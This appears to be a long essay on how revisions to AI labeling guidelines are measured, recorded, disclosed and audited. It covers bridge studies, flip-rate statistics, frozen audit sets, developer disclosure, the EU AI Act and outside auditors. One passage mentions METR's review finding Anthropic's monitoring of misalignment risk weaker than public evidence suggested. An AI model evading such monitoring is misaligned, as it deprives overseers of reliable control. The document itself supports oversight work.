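A reviewer can't judge whether the old text settles a case that nobody has noticed. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases using a codebook for tutoring strategies that two experts had spent six months revising. The researchers had six language models apply the codebook's earliest version to 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions, then sent experts to the utterances on which the models disagreed.

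They scored disagreement on each utterance by the entropy of the six votes, divided by its largest possible value. The score is 0 if all the models choose the same label and 1 if they choose six different ones. An even split between two labels scores 0.39, and an even split among three scores 0.61. He and colleagues then tried three ways of using experts' time on the high-scoring cases:

- Experts edited revisions that a language model had proposed without knowing how they would resolve the disagreements.
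- Experts answered general questions about the rules, without reading the transcripts.
- Experts labeled the disputed cases and explained their reasons, and a language model turned these into rules.

Models that used the codebook based on labels with reasons matched the experts' agreed labels 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the best version based on questions and 57.8 percent for the codebook from the six-month process. Two automatic methods that rewrote the instructions without expert labels did worse than the unrevised first draft.

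The extra expert work took only a few hours, but the experts already knew the task, so comparing those hours with six months somewhat overstates the time saved. A codebook that suits language models may also be a worse guide for people. Still, the experts' reasons can help a team tell clarifications from new rules, as well as improve accuracy. If an expert justifies a label by the existing definition, the team can treat the resulting edit as a clarification, but if the expert brings in a consideration the guideline doesn't mention, the team is probably adding a rule.

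If all the models fill a gap in the guideline the same way, comparing their labels won't reveal it. For example, Pan and colleagues found that models shared a tendency to pick the answer that wins on more criteria. To look for such gaps, people who didn't write the guideline could label a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

### How to run a bridge study

Reading the text can show what a revision ought to do. To find out what it does, a team can run a bridge study, in which labelers judge the same items under the old and new guidelines:

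1. *Freeze an anchor set.* Choose the items before drafting the revision, if possible, so that nobody picks the ones that make it look good. Include ordinary items and extra cases near the boundary of the rule.
2. *Divide the labelers at random.* One group works from the old guideline and another from the new one. Nobody learns which version is new or what the study is for, and nobody discusses the items. Several people judge each item, and the majority decides its label.
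3. *Add a baseline.* A third group also uses the old guideline. Differences between the two groups with the same text show how many labels change without any revision.
4. *Tabulate the flips.* Count them separately by direction and by topic.
5. *Decide what to do with old labels.* Keep them, redo those on the affected topics, or redo them all.

Using separate groups of people for the old and new rules costs more than asking the same people twice. But people who have already judged an item under the old rule may remember their answer and stick to it, or exaggerate the difference between the rules because they can guess what the team is looking for.

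Health statisticians have long used a similar design. When the World Health Organization revises its International Classification of Diseases, the number of deaths from a given cause can jump overnight. To measure the jump, statistical offices code a large set of death certificates twice, once under each version, and calculate a comparability ratio for each cause:

comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new version / deaths assigned to it under the old version

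When the United States moved from the ninth to the tenth revision in 1999, the ratio for influenza and pneumonia was about 0.70, mainly because the new rules more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of another illness on the certificate. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was about 1.55. To compare deaths across the change, a researcher can multiply the old count by the ratio, so 10,000 deaths from influenza and pneumonia under the old version correspond to about 7,000 under the new one. Without the double coding, researchers could have mistaken the effects of the new rules for a real fall in pneumonia deaths and a real rise in Alzheimer's deaths.

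### An example with 400 items

Suppose a company runs a bridge study on 400 answers. Under the old guideline, labelers mark 100 as violating. Under the new one, 38 labels change, 33 from "violating" to "acceptable" and 5 the other way, which leaves 72 violations.

The flip rate is 38/400, or 9.5 percent. Its 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.095 × 0.905 / 400) = 0.029

or 2.9 percentage points, so the rate for all answers of this kind probably lies between 6.6 and 12.4 percent.

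McNemar's test checks whether the flips have a direction. If the revision made the rule neither stricter nor looser overall, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test compares the two counts:

(33 − 5)² / (33 + 5) = 784 / 38 = 20.6

Values above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time, and a value as high as 20.6 about 6 times in a million. The new guideline is more permissive on these items, with the share of violations falling from 25 to 18 percent.

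The baseline group helps to estimate how much of the 9.5 percent is noise. Suppose the two groups with the old guideline disagree on 16 items, 9 in one direction and 7 in the other. Then about 4 percent of labels change even when the guideline doesn't, so part of the 9.5 percent is probably noise. But these disagreements are almost evenly split (McNemar's statistic is 0.25), so noise can't explain a split of 33 to 5.

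A breakdown by topic shows where the rule moved:

| Topic | Items | Now acceptable | Now violating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints that quote the user's own slur | 60 | 21 | 0 |
| Translations and summaries | 50 | 8 | 1 |
| Fiction and song lyrics | 70 | 3 | 1 |
| Slurs the user didn't type | 80 | 0 | 2 |
| Everything else | 140 | 1 | 1 |

If the team wanted to permit quotations only in complaints, the eight flips among translations and summaries are a side effect that someone should review. The table would be useful even if McNemar's statistic were zero, because a revision could loosen the rule for complaints and tighten it equally for lyrics, and users would notice both changes.

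The comparability ratio for violations is 72/100, or 0.72. If violations in the company's monthly reports fall by 28 percent after the revision, the new guideline alone could account for the drop.

The company shouldn't apply the 9.5 percent to its whole dataset, because complaints make up a far larger share of the anchor set than of ordinary data. Suppose complaints make up 1 percent of the old labels, translations and summaries 4 percent, fiction and lyrics 5 percent, slurs the user didn't type 1 percent, and everything else 89 percent. Weighting each topic's flip rate by these shares gives about 2.7 percent. Nearly half of that comes from two flips in the "everything else" row, so the estimate is uncertain.

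Deciding what to do with old labels is easier. If the company has 50,000, it can redo the 2,500 that concern complaints, translations and summaries, and keep the rest. Redoing everything would cost 20 times as much and would mostly reproduce the existing labels. If a revision reorders priorities, the affected labels may be spread over many topics, so the team would first have to search for answers where the two criteria conflict.

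One has to check the old text to tell whether the 21 flips among complaints are a repair or a new rule, because none of these numbers shows which. If the old text already allowed the quotations and labelers had overlooked the exemption, the team has corrected a misreading. If the old text forbade them, the team has changed the rule.

### Separating labeler drift from the revision

Many companies will compare new labels with the ones on file instead of having a group label under the old guideline today. That comparison mixes the effect of the revision with the effect of any change in the labelers since the old labels were made.

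Testing organizations deal with the same problem when they compare essay scores across years. They have this year's raters rescore a sample of last year's essays, preferably mixed in with the new ones so that raters can't tell which are which. Suppose last year's raters gave those essays an average of 3.4 points and this year's raters give them 3.1 under the same scoring rules. This year's raters are stricter by 0.3 points, and the organization can retrain them or adjust the scores. If it does neither, it might report that students had become worse writers.

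Hidden repeats apply this idea to individual labelers. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) asked two annotators to label uses of "rather than" in research papers as annoying, legitimate or unsure. In each of two batches, 40 items from early in an annotator's sequence reappeared later under new identifiers. Although the instructions had not changed, one annotator gave the same label again to only 61 of the 80 repeated items, and the other to 67.

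A company that had revised its guideline between the two passes could easily have blamed the new text for the 19 and 13 changed labels. But most of these changes didn't involve the label "annoying". The first annotator moved three items into that category and four out of it, and the second moved two in and none out. The two annotators therefore changed 8.8 and 2.5 percent of their labels on the simpler question of whether a use is annoying. A flip rate of 9.5 percent from a single labeler would thus be weak evidence of a new rule, which is a good reason to use several labelers per item and to look at the direction of the flips.

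The repeats also couldn't detect a shift between batches, because each item was repeated within the same batch. The second annotator found 5.6 percent of the uses from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in the second, labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Chance may explain part of the rise, since the batches contained different items. To separate drift from the effect of a revision, a company needs to have the same people judge items from before the revision again, under the old text.

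In the 400-item example, suppose the company's labelers found 106 violations in January. In September, the same labelers find 100 using the old guideline again, and the group using the new guideline finds 72. The count has fallen by 34, with about 6 of that due to labeler drift and 28 to the revision. A company that compared only January's labels with the new ones would attribute all 34 to the revision.

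### Frozen audit sets and alarms

AI graders make it practical for a company to repeat such a check after every change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol for researchers who use language models to label business texts. It includes a frozen audit set, by default of 100 items. The recommended mix is 60 percent clear examples, 30 percent items near a boundary between labels, and 10 percent unusual cases that test the limits of the rules.

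The researchers store the file with a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint, so anyone can check whether the set has changed. Camuffo and colleagues forbid all later edits, including corrections. A team that wants to change the set must create a new version and give up comparisons with earlier results.

Whenever the model, its version or its settings change, the team labels the audit set again with the same prompts. It then compares the new kappa with the original one, for instance for agreement with labels that human experts settled on:

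- If kappa changes by less than 0.05, work continues.
- If it changes by 0.05 to 0.10, the team investigates.
- If it changes by 0.10 or more, the team stops and finds the cause or returns to the old setup.

Each check goes into a log with its date, trigger and result. In one illustration, switching to another company's model lowers kappa from 0.68 to 0.52, and the team switches back.

The protocol is meant to detect changes in the grader, so it holds the written instructions fixed. To test a guideline revision, a team would instead hold the model and settings fixed and change the text. In the 400-item example, kappa is 0.89 between the two groups with the old guideline and 0.72 between the old and new guidelines, a drop of 0.17 that would trigger the alarm.

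The thresholds are tight for such a small set. If two labels are equally common, one extra disagreement among 100 items lowers kappa by about 0.02, so three are enough for a warning. Camuffo and colleagues consider 30 to 50 items sufficient for simple labels, but with 50 items, two extra disagreements would trigger the warning. A grader that varies a little between runs could produce those two by chance. Kappa can also stay level while labels change, if as many move toward the experts' labels as away from them. A team should therefore list the items whose labels changed as well as track kappa.

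Small revisions that add up, as in the earlier example of 70 updates a year, can also fail to trigger the alarm if the team compares each version only with the previous one. Comparing every version with the first one avoids this.

### What a bridge study can miss

*Rare cases.* Tai and Li give a rule of thumb for the number of test documents. When all the changes go in one direction, about eight of them are enough for a reliable result, so if a revision affects a share p of the items, the team needs roughly

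n = 8 / p

items. For a change that affects 8 percent of items, that is 100. For one that affects 1 in 1,000, it is 8,000, and an anchor set of 400 random items would most likely contain none of the affected cases. The team can search its data for such cases or write some itself, as long as it doesn't then treat their share of the anchor set as their share of real conversations. This helps only with cases that somebody has thought of.

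A frozen set gradually stops resembling current labeling work, because its answers come from an old model with old faults and people invent new slurs. Labelers who see the same items every few months also start to recognize them. If the items leak into a grader's training data, the grader may just reproduce the labels it learned. Updating the set would break the comparison with past results. To avoid this, a team can build a second set while the first is still usable and label both once under the same guideline, which links the old series of results to the new one.

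*Effects on the model.* The flip rate can't be used to predict how much a model's behavior will change, because the same shift in labels can change one model a great deal and another hardly at all, as the earlier calculations showed. Only a test training run can measure the effect, and 400 items are too few to train on.

A company could run the three-model experiment described earlier on a small scale by training the reward models on a few thousand comparisons from the affected topics and having them score answers to prompts left out of training. If the new-guideline model's scores differ from those of the two old-guideline models by no more than those two models' scores differ from each other, the company has little reason to expect the revision to change its chatbot much. If they differ by more, the company can train a small chat model with each reward model before using the new guideline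 for its main chatbot.

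## What should be versioned, disclosed and audited?

When a guideline revision takes effect, a policy team can run a bridge study to measure what it changes. An auditor who asks two years later why a chatbot began printing slurs can use that result only if someone kept it and linked it to the labels and to the models trained on them. Keeping such a record costs little compared with the labeling. Developers publish very little of this information, and the EU's AI Act doesn't clearly require it.

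### What a sufficient record contains

A company would need to keep six things:

- *The guideline version behind every label.* For an AI grader, this includes the grader's model version, its settings and the examples in its prompt.
- *The full text of every version*, from which software can list the differences.
- *The reason for each revision and the person who approved it.*
- *Training materials and clarifications for labelers.* These include answers in a chat room.
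- *Bridge results*, with the direction and topic of the changed labels.
- *The training runs that used each version*, with the number of labels from each.

An entry for the slur rule might look like this. It is invented, and its bridge results are those of the 400-item example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 2.4, in force from September 14, replaces 2.3 |
| Old text | "The answer contains a slur." |
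| New text | "The answer contains a slur that doesn't appear in the user's message." |
| Kind of revision | Change of rule |
| Reason | Users couldn't get abusive messages quoted in workplace complaints |
| Approval | Head of policy, for complaints only |
| Clarifications | September 21, a trainer in the labelers' chat: "Summaries and translations are fine too." |
| Bridge study | 38 of 400 labels changed, 21 of them on complaints and 9 on translations and summaries |
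| Old labels | 500 on complaints redone, the rest kept |
| Training runs | Reward model 31, October 5. Complaints: all labels under 2.4. Translations and summaries: 2,000 under 2.3 and 3,000 under 2.4 |

Suppose users report in November that the chatbot nearly always quotes slurs in their complaints but repeats them in only about half of their summaries. An auditor looks up the chatbot's version and finds that it learned from reward model 31. Every label on complaints follows the new rule. If labelers choose the cautious answer 30 percent of the time, as in the earlier calculations, the trained model should quote the slur in 84 percent of complaints.

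On translations and summaries, 40 percent of the labels are from the old rule. The cautious answer wins 80 percent of those and 30 percent of the new ones, so its pooled rate is 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 percent. The two rules cancel out, and the model in the example still repeats the slur half the time after training on these labels, as it did before.

The auditor can also find the decision that needs review. The head of policy approved the exemption for complaints only, but the new text was broader, and a trainer confirmed the broader reading a week later. Without the row on clarifications, the auditor might well have blamed the labelers. The calculation describes ideal training, so the auditor would still have to test the model. Something else in the October run could also have contributed.

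A company could also rewrite its record after a scandal. To make such edits detectable, it can give an outside party the SHA-256 hash of each entry on the day the entry takes effect. Camuffo and colleagues suggest storing a hash for a frozen audit set in the same way. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but the outside party can use it to check whether the entry was later changed. This method can't detect clarifications that nobody logged.

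### What developers have disclosed

Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the public documentation of six model families from five companies: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The ten questions for each family included who chose the objectives, what labelers should do when objectives conflict, and how the company selected and trained its labelers. Answers received grades from 0 (nothing available) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science).

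Only OpenAI's InstructGPT paper shared its labeler guidelines as a document, and its link leads to the final version. OpenAI wrote that the instructions had evolved during the project, but outsiders can't compare the final version with what labelers read in the first month.

The other families disclosed less:

- Anthropic published excerpts and screenshots of its 2022 instructions, along with about 160,000 comparisons. It mostly let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, so for those labels the written text was only a small part of the rule.
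- Meta told the people who wrote example answers for Llama 2 to put harmlessness first when a prompt could lead to a problematic response.
- Alibaba listed six labeling criteria for Qwen 2.5, including truthfulness and conciseness, with a short description of each.
- Google's reports on Gemini and Gemma describe safety policies but give almost no information on how it trains labelers.

Disclosure also declined. For three of the six model families, high-quality information was available about early models but became sparse or stopped for later ones. OpenAI published its order of priorities for InstructGPT, for example, but Chalkidis found none for GPT-4 or its successors. The survey suggests reasons besides secrecy: companies now write mostly about new capabilities, they may have nothing new to report about labeling, and AI feedback has replaced much of the human feedback.

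One person graded all the documents in the survey, which was last updated in September 2025. It covers only what companies publish, so a developer with a grade of 0 may keep excellent internal records. None of the ten questions is about whether a company keeps old versions of its guidelines, so the survey can't show how many could give an auditor a changelog.

### Public rulebooks

Companies now disclose more about how they want their models to behave. The table compares two of these disclosures with the manual for people who rate Google's search results.

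| Document | Latest version | Main readers | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | October 29, 2026 | Employees, users and the public | Dated versions and a changelog |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | January 21, 2026 | Claude | Dated document |
| Google's search rater guidelines | September 11, 2025 | About 16,000 raters | Dated editions |

OpenAI's record is the most detailed. Its *Model Release Notes* describe four updates to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such notices, lists another in October 2026 and none after that up to November 24. Anyone can trace a single rule through these versions. In September 2025, OpenAI added a principle that its models should minimize and disclose irreversible side effects. In October 2026, it moved the principle from the root level, which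 nobody can override, to the user level, which users can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found this change in the changelog and regretted it, though he relayed an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference.

Mowshowitz compared the full texts of the two versions and found a change that the announcement had described rather mildly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that OpenAI had organized the Spec around five values, such as honesty and minimizing harm, and had dropped most of its style rules. The cuts included "love humanity" and "be curious", which had been separate sections at the user level. Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style, though OpenAI may have thought that its new value of care covers the same ground. A reader who had only the summary couldn't have raised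 this objection.

A public rulebook is still a poor substitute for the labeling guidelines. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes intended behavior and leaves out some internal policy distinctions. OpenAI usually aims to describe behavior up to three months ahead, and training may lag behind. So a change to the Spec doesn't show that labelers' instructions have changed, and those instructions can change while the Spec stays the same. The Spec also had five public updates in about 14 months, far fewer than the more than 70 that Apple's contractor counted in a year, although the companies and kinds of document differ.

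The gap may have grown in October. People who rate the style of ChatGPT's answers presumably still need instructions on good style, but the public now has less text to compare those instructions with.

In its Spec of October 27, 2025, OpenAI promised further transparency "when we further adapt model behavior in significant ways", and gave system messages and local laws as examples (OpenAI, 2025). A revised labeling guideline that made ChatGPT noticeably more permissive would seem to qualify, but OpenAI could reply that it isn't among the examples. The promise is part of a set of red-line principles that, according to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 update left unchanged.

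Version records also matter for published test results. OpenAI released a chart of how well successive models comply with the Spec, and noted that part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against newer policies. An older model can lose points for following a rule that was correct when OpenAI trained the model.

Anthropic's constitution is close to a labeling guideline, because the company uses it to create training data and to rank responses, as *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic calls it the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude and aims to keep its other guidance and training consistent with the document. Small revisions would probably happen in that other guidance. The constitution also covers only the main, generally available models, and Anthropic has some specialized models that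 don't fully fit it, so an auditor would first have to ask which text applied to the model being audited.

### Google's search manual

Google's manual for search raters is the best evidence that a company can publish its actual rating instructions. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes the current edition, which has 182 pages. Raters use the manual to score how trustworthy each web page is and how well it meets the searcher's needs. A former Google executive testified that raters have to "understand it, internalize it, and take a test on it".

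Google published its guidelines only after copies had leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012. It released a 43-page abridgment of a 161-page text in 2013 and the full document in 2015. Since then outsiders have been able to date its revisions. In March 2024, for instance, Google added significant factual inaccuracies as a sign of an untrustworthy page. In July 2018, it rewrote much of the language on quality around expertise, authoritativeness and trust, and weeks later a change to its ranking system sharply shifted the rankings of health and medical sites. The timing doesn't prove that the new guidelines caused the shift, but site owners had a definite text to examine. Gemini's users have no comparable text for the rule on slurs.

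Google also states in the manual that no single rating can directly change how a page appears in search, which resembles its denials about Gemini's raters. This can be true even if the ratings matter a great deal together, and court records have shown that Google trains its ranking systems partly on them. An auditor with a list of the training runs that used each batch of ratings could determine whether Gemini was trained on them, without relying on a denial or on raters' guesses.

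The September 2025 edition of Google's search rater guidelines added examples for rating AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above search results. Google therefore publishes some of its instructions for judging AI answers, though not the ones its Gemini raters use.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions labeling only for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include AI used in hiring, credit scoring or education, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products.

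| Provision | Whom it binds | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Providers of high-risk systems trained on data | Sound management of data, including "annotation, labelling, cleaning" | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| Annex IV | Providers of high-risk systems | Technical documentation, including "labelling procedures" where relevant | The same dates |
| Annex XI, section 1 | Providers of general-purpose models | Training process, design choices and data | August 2, 2025 |
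| Annex XI, section 2 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Also testing and "alignment and fine-tuning" | August 2, 2025 |

The Act's high-risk duties now start in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2, 2026 and August 2, 2027, respectively. The EU postponed both through its Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *The National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

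Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data is meant to measure and represent. A labeling guideline is more or less a list of such assumptions. Providers must keep the technical documentation up to date and retain it for ten years after the system goes on the market. They must give it to authorities on request, but not to the public.

This is helpful but falls short of the record described above. "Labelling procedures" could mean every version of the guideline or just a paragraph saying that trained staff applied written instructions. Annex IV requires providers to describe relevant changes to the *system* over its lifetime, and a provider could argue that an edit to the labelers' instructions isn't one. A duty to keep the description up to date may even encourage a company to replace the old text with the new.

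Most chatbots also fall outside these provisions. A company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model is the provider of the high-risk system, yet it has probably never read the labeling guidelines used to train that model. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information the supplier will pass on, but it doesn't specify that this includes old labeling guidelines.

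Under Article 53, the developer of the underlying model must document the information listed in Annex XI. This includes the key design choices and their rationale, what the model is designed to optimize for, and how the developer obtained, selected and curated its data. The annex gives cleaning and filtering as examples of curation but doesn't mention labeling. A regulator could reasonably read "what the model is designed to optimise for" as including the criteria labelers applied, since those criteria shape the reward, but a developer could just as reasonably answer with one sentence about helpfulness and safety. For the most capable models, the reference to alignment gives the regulator a stronger basis to ask for more. The developer must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. The Act also requires a public summary of the training content, but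 the summary needn't explain the rules for judging that content.

### Whether outside auditors can see the guidelines

Some outsiders now have far more access than the law gives the public. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access much like an employee's. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

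A third arrangement comes from the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments dated September 29, 2026. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies have to hire auditors before the standards for the audits are settled.

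None of these arrangements is publicly known to cover labeling guidelines. METR's access at Anthropic seems broad enough to include them, but its published work there has covered the risk of misaligned models and how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI's guidelines are in scope only if the company and an assessor agree to include them. A labeling guideline is arguably an internal control under the Accord, because it is a written instruction meant to keep a product within company policy. The standards due in January could settle this.

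METR's work shows why this kind of access is useful. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on misalignment risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who can read the labelers' chat may likewise form a different view of a guideline's history.

An auditor could draw 50 labels at random from a training run and ask for the exact guideline text that applied to each. If 5 percent of the labels have no recorded guideline version, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. The auditor could then ask the people who made a few of the sampled labels, preferably including workers at outside vendors, what rule they had followed, and compare their answers with the text.

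### When an audit expires

An audit describes a model and a guideline on particular dates. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how stable an audit's results are over time. Facchini asked language models from five providers whether to invest in startups and how much. Within each study, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in total.

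A year after the first round, the providers had retired two of its four models and withdrawn a third from the channel the audit used. The fourth was still available under the same name but gave significantly different results. Its preference for founders from elite universities, which all the models showed in every round, had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but they had missed their own deadlines in both cases that Facchini could check.

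Facchini distinguishes *version drift*, in which the provider changes how it delivers a model without renaming it, from *product drift*, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. Customers don't see either kind of drift in the model's answers. The bias lasted because the whole class of models shared it, but the measurement applied to a single model and went out of date. New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, which seems too long given this evidence. Facchini recommends that changes to the model trigger a new audit, that providers be required to announce those changes, and that every response identify the model version that produced it.

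The study is about investment decisions, and only one model survived the year under its own name, so it can't show how fast an audit of a labeling guideline expires. Its reasoning carries over fairly well, though. For a chatbot, different events make different parts of an audit obsolete:

| Event | What needs a new check |
|---|---|
| The company revises the guideline | The text, and labels made from then on |
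| It replaces the AI grader | New labels, even under the same text |
| It adds or removes a batch of labels | The mix of versions, and any reward model trained on it |
| It trains and releases a new model | The chatbot's behavior |

Revising the guidelines doesn't affect the chatbot already in use, so an audit of that chatbot's behavior stays valid until the company releases a new one. But a new training run can change the behavior months after the last revision, for instance because the share of old labels in the training data has fallen. An auditor who checks only the guidelines would miss this change.

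The developer makes all these changes itself, so it can know the exact day an audit expires, whereas Facchini's investors depend on a provider's announcements. If each response has a version number, a good record would let an auditor trace one strange answer to the model, then to the training run, the labels and the guideline text used to produce them.

Some systems change too often to audit after every change. RARE, the method that rewrites rubrics during training, made 3,336 changes in one set of runs. An auditor could review a random 100 of them. If none is harmful, probably less than 3 percent of all the changes are, which could still mean about 100 harmful ones. That may be acceptable for a rule against slurs but not for one about weapons, and the company should exclude rules like the one about weapons from automatic revision.

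### Objections to disclosure

Companies have several reasons to keep guidelines private, and some are stronger than others.

Companies may want to keep their guidelines as trade secrets, because detailed instructions with hundreds of corner cases cost a lot to develop and a competitor could copy them quickly. This is a fair reason not to publish everything, but a weaker reason to withhold the instructions from an auditor bound to secrecy. Google has published its search manual for more than ten years without giving up its ranking system. Publishing a chatbot's guideline is riskier, because a competitor could put the rubric straight into its own AI grader, whereas using the search manual also requires an index of the web.

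Disclosing guidelines can help people game them. Anyone who reads the new slur rule learns that typing the word first is enough, though users would find this out in minutes anyway. Knowing the exact boundary on weapons or child safety could help someone stay just inside it, so those sections should remain confidential. The search manual is again an encouraging example. Site owners have a strong financial motive to exploit it but can't do so directly, because they have to satisfy a ranking system whose details Google keeps secret. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot's user deals directly with the trained model.

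Most of the expense would come from bridge studies. One study with 400 answers, three groups and three labelers per group takes 3,600 judgments. Running one for each of 70 revisions a year would take 252,000, about five times the 50,000 labels in the earlier example. A company could instead run an AI grader on the anchor set after every revision, and pay people only when many labels change or when the team classifies the revision as a change of rule. Six human studies a year would take 21,600 judgments.

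I think the most serious objection to publishing every edit, rather than allowing confidential access, is that journalists and politicians would search the edits for words like "racism" or "Trump", as happened with Apple's leaked document, and treat a routine update as a change of allegiance. Companies might respond by making their guidelines vague or giving sensitive instructions only in meetings, which would leave auditors worse off. This reaction isn't certain, though. When Mowshowitz compared the two versions of the Model Spec, he called most of the line edits improvements and judged the new document similar to the old one. Readers may be more suspicious of a leaked text than a published one.

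These objections support giving auditors the full record and the public a summary. For the invented revision, the summary could read, "September 14: the model may repeat a user's own slur when it drafts a complaint. In tests, this changed 21 of 60 labels." Outsiders would learn the date, topic and rough size of the change and could test the models from before and after it on the same requests, while competitors would learn very little.

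A summary can mislead even when every sentence in it is true, as the cuts to OpenAI's "style" rules suggest. The line above omits the nine label changes on translations and summaries that the head of policy had not approved. The auditor should therefore compare every public summary with the full entry, and have the right to say publicly when a summary leaves something out.
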